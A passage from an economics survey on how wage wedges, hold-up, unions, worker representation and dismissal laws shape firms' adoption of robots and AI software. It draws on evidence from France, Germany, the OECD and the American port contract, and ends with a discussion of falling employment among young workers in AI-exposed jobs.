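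Workers could also solve the problem by paying for part of the machine. If they gave the firm 50 in advance and later captured 65, they and the firm would each gain 15. Caballero and Hammour (1998), in *Jobless growth*, explain that this seldom happens because workers have little wealth, they may not know what the firm is really buying, and neither side can easily make a binding commitment.

Hold-up is also less severe if the two sides expect to deal with each other for years, because workers who take too much of the return on one machine may discourage the firm from buying another. Secrecy can also reduce hold-up. *Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* studies a buyer who invests before bargaining with a seller. If the seller cannot see the investment and makes offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently, even without a contract or any bargaining power. A firm may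 be in a similar position if its workers cannot tell how much it has spent, but this is less likely for visible investments such as a new production line.

### Machines that leave less to capture

Workers can hold up a firm only if it still needs them once the machine is in place, so a firm that fears hold-up can choose equipment that needs fewer workers. Suppose a firm can build one of two plants, each costing 100 with no resale value. The staffed plant returns 130 after paying workers what they could earn elsewhere, but the workers would capture half of that, leaving the firm with 65. The automated plant returns only 110, but it has no workers, so the firm keeps the full amount.

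| Plant | Total gain | Firm's gain without a binding contract | Firm's gain with a binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed | 30 | −35 | 15 |
| Automated | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without a contract, the firm builds the automated plant, which leaves the economy 20 worse off than the staffed plant would. Strong bargaining has shifted investment from equipment that needs workers to equipment that replaces them. With a binding contract that split the gain equally, the firm would choose the staffed plant.

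Caballero and Hammour put this choice into a model of a whole economy and apply it to France. Equipment in the model is putty-clay, so firms can change its design only when they build new plant. When workers gain power, they can capture part of the return on existing plant, so pay and the labour share rise at first. Firms then design new plant that needs fewer workers. In *The Macroeconomics of Specificity*, Caballero and Hammour describe this as capital partly "excluding" labour from production.

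French data broadly follow this sequence. From the late 1960s, French workers won large pay rises, stronger job protection and higher benefits. The labour share of business income rose from about 67 per cent to 72 per cent, then fell to 62 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s. Unemployment rose from about 3 per cent in the early 1970s to over 10 per cent. Capital per unit of output grew from about 2.5 to 2.8, while the American figure hardly changed.

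The table shows the model's long-run results under the labour market rules of the late 1960s and those of the early 1990s. Pay is measured relative to its growth trend.

| Outcome | 1960s rules | 1990s rules, same technology | 1990s rules, firms change technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Pay per worker (1960s rules = 100) | 100 | 101.6 | 98.0 |
| Labour share | 69% | 71% | 64% |
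| Capital per unit of output | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
| Age at which firms scrap equipment | 16 years | 18 years | 21 years |

Workers with jobs would keep a small pay rise if firms could not change their technology, but when firms can change it, even those workers end up with lower pay. The last row shows that stronger bargaining can slow and speed up automation at the same time. High unemployment worsens workers' alternatives and holds down pay, so firms keep old equipment for longer, but when they replace it, they choose designs that use less labour.

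The unemployment figures are weak evidence for the theory, because Caballero and Hammour chose the size of two changes in the rules so that unemployment in the model would reach about 12 per cent. The fall in the labour share and the rise in capital are better tests, but they depend on the assumption that firms can easily replace labour in new plant. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of labour relative to capital raises the ratio of capital to labour by 6 per cent. Caballero and Hammour's rough estimates of this effect for new plant range from 2.4 to 6.5 per cent. The model also predicts a rise in investment that did not happen in France.

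Hall's (1998) comment on *Jobless growth* contrasts Caballero and Hammour's account with the earlier view that Europe had high unemployment because wages were stuck above the level needed for full employment. If Caballero and Hammour are right, unemployment can hold pay down while workers keep the power that led firms to choose labour-saving equipment, so low pay growth does not show that workers have lost that power.

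### How the threat of automation lowers pay

Bargaining power affects which machines firms choose, but machines also affect bargaining power. Suppose a worker produces $34 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and the firm would earn nothing from the job without them. The two sides have $14 to share, so an equal split gives a wage of $27.

Now a machine appears that can do the same work for $24 an hour. The firm can earn $10 an hour without the worker, so keeping the worker adds only $4 to what the two sides would otherwise earn. If they split that equally, the wage is $22 an hour. The worker keeps the job and the firm never buys the machine, but its availability has cut pay by $5 an hour.

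*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models the American economy with firms that have to search for workers. A firm can fill a vacancy with a robot instead of a worker, which strengthens its position when it negotiates with an applicant. In a boom, automation becomes more profitable and the threat of using a robot grows, so wages rise less than they otherwise would. The option to automate also makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them, and employment can rise while the threat of automation holds down pay.

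In the estimated model, as in American data from 1985 to 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people varies about 40 times as much as real wages. When firms in the model cannot automate, it varies only about nine times as much. This supports Leduc and Liu's explanation for sluggish wages only indirectly, because they estimated the model from data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, not robot purchases. Something else that held down pay in booms could have produced similar patterns in these data. In the published version, Leduc and Liu (2024) keep the conclusion that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power.

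*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) looks for the effect in individual occupations, using an American household survey and an index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowers wages even where firms have not adopted the technology, and more so in labour markets with more union members. It also reduces the extra pay workers get for experience in an occupation. The union result makes sense if unionised workers earn larger rents and so have more to lose. But an index of occupations is a rough measure of the threat, and occupations that are easy to automate may also be easy to send abroad, which would weaken their workers' bargaining position too.

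By contrast, the increase in employer power that Byambasuren found in East Germany occurred in areas with weaker unions. Strong unions may have more pay to lose but may also be better able to resist. The two studies also use different measures, as Arnoud looks at wages while Byambasuren compares wages with the value workers add.

Balcázar argues in *Unions and robots* that automation can also weaken unions, because strikes cost an employer less once machines do part of the work. Union membership in the mostly rich countries of the OECD fell from about 35 per cent of workers in 1970 to 17 per cent in 2014, though the decline had many other causes.

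These effects make simple comparisons of pay and machines misleading. Suppose unions in two towns have won $27 an hour, and the $24 machine becomes available only in the second town. Half the firms there buy it because pay is $27, and the other half use the threat of buying it to cut pay to $22. A researcher would find lower pay and more machines in the second town and might wrongly conclude that high pay discourages automation. To measure the effect of bargaining power, a researcher needs a change in it that has nothing to do with machines, such as a new law on union rights.

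Comparing adopters with firms without machines in the second town would also be misleading. The firms without machines have cut pay because of the threat, and the comparison would miss that part of automation's effect. Byambasuren avoids this problem by measuring the threat across whole local labour markets.

### Why dismissal costs can encourage or prevent automation

Laws that make it expensive to dismiss people discourage automation by raising the cost of replacing workers whom a firm already employs. But they also encourage automation by raising the expected cost of hiring, because the firm may have to dismiss a new worker later.

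Suppose dismissing a worker costs $50,000, nearly a year's pay at $27 an hour. Spread over five years of full-time work, or 10,000 hours, that is $5 an hour. The firm also expects to have to dismiss one in five workers for other reasons during those years, which adds an average of $1 an hour to the cost of employing someone.

| Decision | Cost of a worker | Cost of the machine | Choice without dismissal costs | Choice with dismissal costs |
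|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a current worker with a $24 machine | $28 | $29 | Machine | Worker |
| Fill a new post or buy a $27.50 machine | $28 | $27.50 | Worker | Machine |

The two cost columns include dismissal costs. The law saves the current worker's job and prevents a wasteful machine purchase, since the worker's alternative is worth only $20. For the new post, the law causes an even more wasteful purchase. Protection for current workers may also be temporary, because the firm can wait until a worker retires or quits and then buy the machine without dismissing anyone.

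The effect also depends on who receives the $50,000. If it is severance pay, the worker gets what the firm loses, and people may accept lower starting pay in return for the protection. If the firm spends it on legal procedures, neither side gets it. Caballero and Hammour cite a 1985 European Commission survey in which employers considered notice periods and legal procedures a bigger problem than redundancy payments, especially in France.

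Severance pay could prevent wasteful automation of existing jobs. If the firm had to compensate the displaced worker for the loss of $7 an hour, the $24 machine would cost it $31 and the $18 machine $25. It would then buy only the $18 machine, which is best for the economy. But unless starting pay fell, the same payment would discourage hiring and could lead firms to choose machines for new jobs.

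Lommerud and Straume find that dismissal costs make firms less willing to invest in labour-saving technology, because they can save less by cutting staff. Firms also become less willing to risk investing in a technology that might fail. But unions become less opposed to new technology, because fewer of their members would lose their jobs. Dismissal costs therefore slow adoption if firms control the choice of technology, but may speed it up if unions can block it.

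In Lommerud and Straume's model, better alternatives for workers, such as higher unemployment benefits, make both firms and unions more willing to adopt the technology. They therefore conclude that "flexicurity", the combination of weak job protection and generous unemployment support used in some Nordic countries, encourages adoption when firms decide. When unions have a veto, weak job protection and generous support have opposite effects on adoption. Labour is the only input in the model, and the firm already has a technology that needs workers, so the model leaves out the choice between hiring for a new post and buying a machine (the second row of the table). Caballero and Hammour include that choice, and in their model higher dismissal costs lead firms to use more capital per worker.

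Janiak and Wasmer (2014), in *Employment Protection and Capital-Labor Ratios*, explain why job protection could also reduce capital per worker. Protection leads firms to keep some less productive workers, which lowers the value of the machines they operate. But workers who expect to stay have more reason to learn skills that are useful only in their firm, and if those skills make equipment more productive, the firm buys more of it. In their model, the effect on skills is stronger when protection is weak, and the effect of keeping less productive workers is stronger when it is strict, so capital per worker rises and then falls as protection increases.

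The extra equipment in Janiak and Wasmer's model helps experienced workers instead of replacing them. In Caballero and Hammour's model, firms use more capital per worker so that they need fewer workers. Researchers who study dismissal rules by measuring only capital per worker cannot tell these two responses apart.

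## Evidence on unions, worker representation and dismissal rules

Countries with stronger labour rights install more robots in industries whose equipment is hard to resell. Machine makers also patent more automation when their customers' low-skilled workers become more expensive. Both results suggest that high pay and bargaining power can speed up automation. But American firms patent less after a union wins a workplace vote, and countries with strict dismissal laws tend to install fewer robots.

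### Robots and total investment across countries

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente 2022) compares industrial robots, which mostly replace labour, with total investment, which goes mainly on buildings, vehicles and tools that need people to use them. If hold-up matters, stronger labour rights should lead firms to use more robots but invest less overall. Both effects should be largest where sunk costs are high, meaning that firms can recover little of what they spend on equipment.

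Presidente reasons that equipment must be hard to resell in industries where firms buy little of it second-hand. By this measure, based on American data from 1994, sunk costs are highest in car making and chemicals and lowest in construction. Presidente then uses difference-in-differences to test whether the gap in robot use between industries, such as car making and construction, is wider in countries with strong labour rights. This removes the effect of anything that influences all industries in a country equally, such as its tax system or general wage level.

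The data cover 18 industries in OECD countries other than the United States from 1993 to 2015. The table shows the effect of raising each measure of labour's strength from 0 to 1 in an industry whose sunk costs are one standard deviation above average.

| Measure of labour's strength | New robots a year per thousand employees |
|---|---|
| Labour rights in the constitution | +0.23 |
| Employee representation | +0.40 |
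| Share of employees covered by union agreements | +0.27 |
| Share of employees in a union | −0.08 |

These effects look large relative to the average industry's 0.47 or so robots installed a year per thousand employees, but they are for a difference across the full range, and countries rarely differ by that much. A typical difference in employee representation, of one standard deviation, changes annual installations by about 0.08 robots per thousand employees, or 17 per cent of the average. Only the result for representation is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the result for union membership is indistinguishable from zero.

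In industries with high sunk costs, however, constitutional labour rights reduce total investment per worker by about a quarter, and employee representation has a similar effect. Hold-up can explain both this fall and the extra robots, whereas a wage wedge could explain only the robots, since firms normally use more capital per worker when labour becomes more expensive.

A separate comparison of 53 countries suggests that labour institutions account for up to a third of the differences in robot adoption between 1995 and 2013, about as much as ageing populations do. Robot use also grew faster in countries and industries that had more strikes before 1995.

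Presidente warns that industry totals cannot establish cause and effect. Car making has very high sunk costs and uses almost half of all robots in the OECD, so some other feature of car factories in countries with strong labour rights could produce much of the result. Japan also fits the result poorly, because its car industry has roughly as many robots per worker as France's, but union agreements cover well under 20 per cent of Japanese employees and almost all French ones.

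### Union elections in the United States

American employees usually have to win a workplace vote before their employer must bargain with a union. *The causal effect of labor unions on innovation* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2013) compares firms where the union narrowly won with firms where it narrowly lost. A firm where 51 per cent of employees voted for the union should be much like one where 49 per cent did, so later differences between them are probably due to the union.

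One study finds that a union victory reduces the number of patents by 8.7 per cent and a measure of their quality by 12.5 per cent. Hold-up is a natural explanation, because spending on research is mostly a sunk cost. But the study counts patents of every kind, and a firm could invent less overall while devoting a larger share of its research to saving labour.

In *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, Wang and Young (2024) find that unionisation reduces an establishment's employment and its chance of survival, and that firms shift production to other sites. The losses are largest where managers are likely to be most opposed to unions. A researcher who saw only the lost jobs might wrongly attribute them to automation.

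### Works councils and robots in Europe

Besides bargaining, workers can influence investment through a works council, an elected body that managers must inform and consult. The council can advise on how to introduce a machine and who needs retraining. Economists call this influence "voice".

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a union, works council or similar body, and 7 per cent used robots. Within the same country and industry, workplaces with representatives were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots. But they tended to be larger, and larger workplaces use more robots. Controlling for size, age and other characteristics reduces the difference to 1.4 points, still about a fifth of the average rate of robot use. For software that analyses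 data to improve production or services, the same controls reduce the difference from 15 to 3.8 points.

Managers also reported how much influence representatives had on particular decisions in the previous three years. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each group of workplaces was to use robots than workplaces without representatives.

| Type of decision | No decisions made | Little or no influence | Moderate or great influence |
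|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −0.9 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Work organisation | −2.3 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| Working time | −1.1 | +0.5 | +3.9 |
| Dismissals | +0.1 | +1.7 | +2.8 |

Belloc and colleagues conclude that representatives encourage new technology mainly by making it easier to retrain staff and reorganise work. The first three rows fit this view, because robots were most common where representatives had the most influence.

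But the row for dismissals shows much the same pattern. A possible explanation is that representatives make it harder to dismiss people, which could lead firms to prefer machines. Belloc and colleagues consider the support for this explanation weak, because robots are more common even where representatives had little influence on dismissals. However, robots are also more common where representatives had little influence on work organisation, so the objection applies to their preferred explanation too. The case against the dismissal explanation is stronger for data-analysis software, which is more common in workplaces with representatives even where nobody was dismissed.

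They also test whether representatives lead firms to automate by raising pay. The survey has no wage data, so they group workplaces by whether firms in the same country and industry mostly negotiate pay locally or at a higher level. Representatives are associated with more robots only where pay is set at a higher level and they have little control over it. This suggests that local pay bargaining does not explain why workplaces with representatives have more robots. It does not rule out a wedge created by the national or industry agreement, which would affect workplaces with and without representatives.

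The link between worker representation and robot use comes mainly from industries where many people do unpleasant or physically demanding work. Representatives there may welcome machines that take over the worst tasks. Any extra pay in those jobs may also be compensation for the working conditions rather than a rent. The link appears only in countries that are ageing quickly, where scarce labour gives firms another reason to automate.

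A second part of the study uses an Italian law that lets employees set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 staff. Firms just above this threshold are 6 percentage points more likely than those just below it to invest in advanced digital tools, but no more likely to buy robots. They also provide more training, with no sign of job losses. The result depends on the type of technology and the statistical method, and it may not apply to large factories. Italian dismissal law also changes at 15 employees. Belloc and colleagues try to allow for such rules, but their effects are hard to separate completely from those of worker representation.

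In Germany, works councils seem to protect existing staff when plants adopt robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, link workers' employment records to data on robots in individual plants. Workers are less likely to leave or lose their jobs during automation if their plant has a works council, particularly when replacement workers are hard to find. Plants with strong worker representation can therefore adopt robots without workers immediately losing their rents, though the firm might still hire fewer people for those jobs later.

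### Workers on German company boards

German law used to require firms of a certain type to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees management. A reform ended this requirement for firms incorporated after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares firms incorporated shortly before and after that date.

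Firms with workers on the board had 40 to 50 per cent more long-term capital, although the hold-up theory might lead one to expect them to invest less. They also had more capital per worker, while pay was no different. In a 2020 version of the paper, Jäger and colleagues concluded more cautiously that board seats "if anything" increase investment.

This is weaker evidence against hold-up than it first appears, because the board seats do not seem to have increased workers' bargaining power over wages, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute. Workers with a third of the seats can share information and question managers' plans, but they cannot outvote the owners or claim part of a machine's return. Hold-up requires workers to be able to take a share of that return, so the theory gives little reason to expect lower investment here.

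The extra capital may not be automation either. Firms with workers on the board outsourced less, and a firm that makes its own parts needs equipment to make them. Some of the extra investment may therefore have created work inside the firm instead of replacing workers.

### Dismissal rules

Across nineteen Western countries between 2006 and 2016, stricter dismissal laws were associated with fewer new robots. One would expect this if dismissal costs mainly deter firms from replacing current staff. The link was less negative in capital-intensive industries.

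This need not contradict Presidente's finding that labour-friendly institutions increase robot use, because Presidente measures rights to organise, bargain and strike. Those rights help workers claim a larger share of the returns from investment, while dismissal laws affect the cost of replacing people. A country can have strong unions and weak job protection, or the reverse, so studies that combine the two in one index may hide opposite effects.

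From the 1970s, many American state courts made it easier for workers to sue over unfair dismissal, and they did so at different times, which provides another test. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found in 2007 that manufacturing plants in these states then used more capital per worker, while their total factor productivity fell. Fewer people joined or left employers. These results fit the theory that dismissal costs distort firms' choices, but employment also grew strongly, which the theory does not predict. The three economists therefore called their findings tentative.

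Jan Bena, Hernán Ortiz-Molina and Elena Simintzi (2022) used the same court decisions to study patents and found that firms responded by inventing more new production processes. Not every new process is automation, since it may save materials or energy instead of labour. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Induced Automation Innovation* that automation inventions can also be products. A new industrial robot is a product for the company that sells it, even though its buyers use it to automate.

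Stricter job protection may also change the kind of equipment that firms buy. In a 2016 study of 14 rich countries, Gilbert Cette, Jimmy Lopez and Jacques Mairesse found that stricter protection increased ordinary equipment and buildings per worker but reduced investment in research. It had no clear effect on computers and communications equipment. Firms may therefore replace some labour with established machinery while avoiding riskier technology. This would help explain why capital per worker can rise in countries where robots spread slowly.

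### How wages affect the invention of machines

Most firms buy their machines from specialist makers, whose incentive to invent depends partly on the wages their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues use this to separate the effect of wages from other influences on the makers' research.

They identify the technical categories of machinery in which patents often contain terms such as "robot" or "numerical control". They count all patents in those categories as automation, because a single patent's wording is a poor guide to what the invention does. They estimate the wages that each company's customers pay by averaging wages across 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the company had sought more patents before 1995.

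Suppose a Japanese machine maker had half its earlier patents in Japan, 30 per cent in Germany and 20 per cent in the United States, and that wages are similar in all three countries. If low-skilled wages in Germany rise by 10 per cent, the average low-skilled wage the company's customers pay rises by about 3 per cent. Another Japanese company with no German customers sees no such increase but has the same taxes and research costs at home. Hémous and colleagues can therefore compare companies from the same country that sell to different parts of the world.

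Among 3,236 companies between 1997 and 2011, a 1 per cent increase in customers' low-skilled wages led to 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents two years later. For the Japanese company, that would mean roughly 6 to 15 per cent more patents. Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, probably because automated machinery needs skilled people to run it. The same companies' other machinery patents hardly responded to wages, so the results do not simply reflect growing demand for machines.

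A simulation suggests that the effect builds up over time. If skilled wages had been 10 per cent lower relative to unskilled ones, automation's share of machinery patents would have been 4.3 percentage points higher on average, about as much as the share actually rose over the period. More than half of the effect comes from companies building on earlier inventions, including one another's. By contrast, a wage increase stops affecting purchases of an existing machine once every firm that wants the machine has it.

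Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 provide a test in the opposite direction, because they encouraged more people to seek work and lowered labour costs, particularly for low-skilled workers. After the reforms, foreign machine makers that relied more on the German market produced fewer automation patents than those that relied on it less. Their automation patents also fell relative to their other machinery patents.

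These results are good evidence that expensive labour encourages people to invent machines that replace it, but much weaker evidence about the effects of wage wedges. Hémous and colleagues treat new regulations and changes in the supply of workers as equally useful sources of wage variation, which is reasonable for studying how inventors respond. However, a shortage of workers, unlike a wage rule, raises pay without creating a wedge. The Hartz reforms changed the supply of labour, so they do not isolate the effect of a wedge either.

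The findings are compatible with the fall in patents after American union elections. A firm that does research can lose part of the return to its own workers, but not to its customers' workers. Strong unions could therefore discourage invention in the firms where they organise while encouraging machine makers elsewhere to develop automation for those firms.

### The East Coast port contract

In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), was negotiating with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Fortune (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000, and Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* at 20,000. The strike ended with a promise to raise top pay by 62 per cent over six years,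 from $39 to $63 an hour.

Automation remained unsettled. The two sides extended the old contract to 15 January 2025, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2025). The ILA said talks broke down in November because employers wanted to introduce semi-automated equipment after promising not to. The two sides reached a deal in January, and almost 99 per cent of union members who voted approved it in February, Fortune reports.

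USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 2030, prohibits some technology and sets conditions for the rest:

- **Banned equipment.** Employers may not use fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". They also may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships.
- **Other new technology.** An employer must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing and job protection. If they and a national committee both fail to agree, an arbitrator decides.
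- **Cranes in the container yard.** Operators may control new yard cranes remotely, but each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time. Existing rail-mounted cranes keep their current staffing.
- **Enforcement.** A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

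Semi-automated yard cranes can do part of their work without an operator. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, one person can oversee several of them by video. If, for example, one operator earning $63 an hour could do the work of three, the terminal would save $126 an hour. The staffing rule takes away much of the saving from this technology by requiring an operator for each crane. The terminal then gains only if the cranes move containers faster or stack them more tightly.

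Whether that is good for the economy depends on what the technology costs and what the workers could earn elsewhere. If each operator could earn $30 an hour in another job, removing two would free labour worth $60 an hour. Technology that cost $100 an hour would save the terminal $26 but leave the economy $40 worse off, so the rule would prevent waste. But the rule could also block technology that cost $40 an hour, which would leave the economy $20 better off.

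Another part of the contract gives dockworkers a share of the gains from an older technology, the shipping container. Containers sharply reduced the work of loading cargo by hand, and since 1960 shipping companies have paid a royalty on each ton of containerised cargo that union members do not pack or unpack. Much of the money goes to dockworkers as extra pay. The royalty depends on the amount of cargo, so a terminal cannot reduce it by employing fewer people.

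In this respect the royalty resembles the fixed group payment in the earlier example of efficient bargaining. But the hourly wage was low in that example and is high in the port contract, so port employers still have a strong reason to cut staff, and the union relies on staffing rules to stop them.

The dispute also shows why wage wedges and hold-up are hard to separate. Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, argues that employers want automated equipment partly to weaken strikes. A terminal that replaced its operators would avoid both their $63 wage and the risk of them stopping work while ships waited.

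On the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union, some terminals already use fully autonomous cranes. Strong unions can therefore reach different agreements about machines, although differences in ports and cargo may also matter.

### Wedge, hold-up, voice or industry?

Data on pay and on different kinds of equipment could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Machines that replace workers | Other equipment per worker | Pay |
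|---|---|---|---|
| Wage wedge | More | The same or more | Higher |
| Hold-up | More | Less | Higher |
| Voice | More, especially for unpleasant work | More | Little change |

Presidente's results best fit the hold-up explanation, and the German board results fit the voice explanation. The link between works councils and robots fits more than one explanation, because the European survey doesn't measure pay or total investment.

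Hold-up and a wage wedge are especially hard to tell apart, because workers who can threaten a firm's investment usually use that power to win higher pay. In Presidente's model, wages rise with sunk costs for this reason. The distinction still matters for policy, because a binding contract would solve the hold-up problem but could leave the wedge in place.

None of the robot studies compares workers' pay with what the same people could earn elsewhere. They can therefore suggest that bargaining power leads firms to use more machines, but not that those machines waste resources. A stronger test would track pay, robots and other equipment in the same firms after a change in bargaining law, as well as what displaced workers earned in their next jobs.

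The effect of unions on automation is also hard to isolate because large factories with repetitive work are easier both to organise and to automate. In the European survey, controlling for workplace size and other basic characteristics removed most of the difference in robot use, and unmeasured differences could account for some of what remained.

Robots may also change which workplaces have unions. *Unions and robots* finds that robots reduced union membership in the United States between 2004 and 2014. It suggests that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more by spending time on union activity. If so, a survey taken after robots arrive would find fewer unions in automated workplaces and could understate how much unions had encouraged automation.

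## Whether the same forces apply to AI software

Most research on wages and automation covers robots, kiosks and older office software. A firm considering AI also compares the technology's cost with the wage, so a wage wedge can again lead it to automate too much. But the cost of AI can fall quickly, and a wedge may then affect only when a firm automates a task, not whether it does.

### When the cost of AI falls through the band

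The full cost of using AI should be compared with the band between what a worker could earn elsewhere and the worker's wage. That cost includes the software fee and the labor needed to connect the software to the firm's records, check its output and correct its mistakes.

In this example, a claims clerk earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. The table gives hypothetical costs for each hour of labour that AI could replace.

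| Year | Software fee | Checking | Integration | Full cost | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $12 | $6 | $30 | Worker |
| 2 | $7 | $12 | $5 | $24 | AI |
| 3 | $3 | $11 | $4 | $18 | AI |

Without the wedge, the firm would wait until year 3 to automate. The wedge brings automation forward by a year and wastes $4 an hour during that year, or about $8,000 for a full-time job. The clerk still loses $7 an hour from year 3 on, when the firm would have automated anyway.

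The waste depends on how long the cost of automation stays below the wage but above what the worker could earn elsewhere. If the wage is 35 per cent above that alternative, a cost that halves every year passes through this range in about five months, while one that falls by 10 per cent a year takes nearly three years.

The full cost may also fall much more slowly than the software fee. If checking takes $22 of a supervisor's time for each hour of work the software replaces, even free software costs the firm $22 an hour. The task then stays in the band, and the wedge keeps causing waste, until checking becomes cheaper.

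Two recent models assume very different costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses an illustrative cost of 30 per cent of the wage, or $8.10 in this example. At that cost, the wedge does not affect the choice. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates costs from 70 to 100 per cent of the wage, or $18.90 to $27, which covers the whole band. Neither model uses a measured cost for a particular task, so they cannot show how often wedges affect decisions about AI.

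### Which office workers earn rents

Minimum wages probably matter less in offices than in shops, hotels and restaurants. Office workers are more likely to earn rents from licences, seniority pay or a job at a large firm.

Licensing can raise a profession's pay and also keep AI from doing some of its work. If the law requires a licensed professional to approve a document, a firm can automate the research and drafting but still needs the professional for the approval. The largest wage gap may therefore be in a task that AI is not allowed to do.

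Under seniority pay, a firm may pay people less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later, which gives them a reason to stay. The firm can therefore save money by replacing experienced staff, but if it does, younger employees may stop believing that their own pay will rise.

Large firms often pay more than small ones for similar work, although some of the difference may reflect workers' ability. Large firms can also spread the cost of integrating AI over more employees. So if they adopt AI first, higher wages are only one possible reason.

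Pay data could eventually show whether AI is removing rents from office jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that pay gaps within groups of college-educated Americans have widened since the 1980s, while gaps within groups without a degree stayed flat and then narrowed from the 1990s. They think automation of high-rent jobs helps explain the difference. If AI now automates high-rent office jobs, pay gaps among similar graduates should start to narrow too.

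### The employment gap among young workers

So far, employment has fallen mainly among young workers, although seniority pay might lead one to expect firms to use AI to replace experienced staff first.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, study payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

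The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the occupations most exposed to AI and those least exposed. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in such use is associated with a 10 per cent fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, but a fall of less than 1 per cent among workers over 40.

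Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, but it is unclear how much of this decline AI caused. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this control may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

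The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative employment of young workers has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Rising interest rates are a less likely explanation, since controlling for them hardly changes the result. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

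### Can wage wedges explain the gap?

The prediction that firms automate high-rent jobs first applies within groups of similar workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo define partly by age, so it does not imply that older workers will lose their jobs before younger ones. A 23-year-old who earns $30 an hour at a software company and could earn $20 elsewhere has a rent of $10 an hour, while a 45-year-old colleague who earns $60 and could earn $58 at a competitor has a rent of $2. To test the prediction, researchers would need to know what young people who missed out on jobs exposed to AI earn instead.

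The prediction also assumes that new technology is not much better at low-rent tasks than at high-rent ones. This may not hold for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, but complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. If junior staff's tasks pay small rents, AI could take over low-rent work first simply because it can do that work.

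This would be consistent with the theory, but wedges would no longer explain which jobs disappear. It would also make automation more beneficial. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity formula, the term for lost rents becomes a gain if the automated jobs pay below-average rents, because displaced workers move, on average, to jobs where they add more to output. They would have to find such jobs first, which may be hard for people without experience.

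Dismissal costs are another explanation, since a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, AI systems and people apply for the same jobs. When AI costs 90 per cent of the wage or more, firms dismiss nobody, because the saving does not cover the cost of dismissal. Yet AI raises unemployment by 9.2 percentage points when it costs as much as a worker, compared with 4.1 points when it costs 70 per cent as much.

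More expensive AI does more harm in this model partly because firms expand less and create fewer openings for people. The AI systems also apply to five firms in each period, while a person meets with about one, so AI fills many jobs without being cheaper. That assumption poorly describes how firms buy software. Still, the simulation shows that AI can displace people even when firms dismiss no one.

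Dismissal costs alone cannot explain why the gap appears only among young workers. They should also discourage firms from hiring experienced people in occupations exposed to AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable fall for older workers. Dismissal costs combined with AI's strength in codified knowledge fit the data better, and this explanation does not require a wage wedge.

There is little sign that rising pay for young workers led firms to replace them. Their starting pay shows no clear relationship with AI exposure. However, if AI became cheaper, automation could become profitable even if wages stayed the same.

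Pay that does not adjust could also create a new wedge between what junior staff earn and what their alternatives are worth. If fewer firms want to hire them, their alternatives get worse while their starting pay stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention slow wage adjustment as one possible reason why employment changed more than pay. However, their data cover only base pay, so firms may have cut bonuses or share awards instead.

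### Do higher labour costs lead firms to adopt AI?

There is little direct evidence on whether wage floors or unions lead firms to adopt AI. Dai and Qiu found that minimum wages raise IT budgets, but this finding predates generative AI and does not separate AI from other technology.

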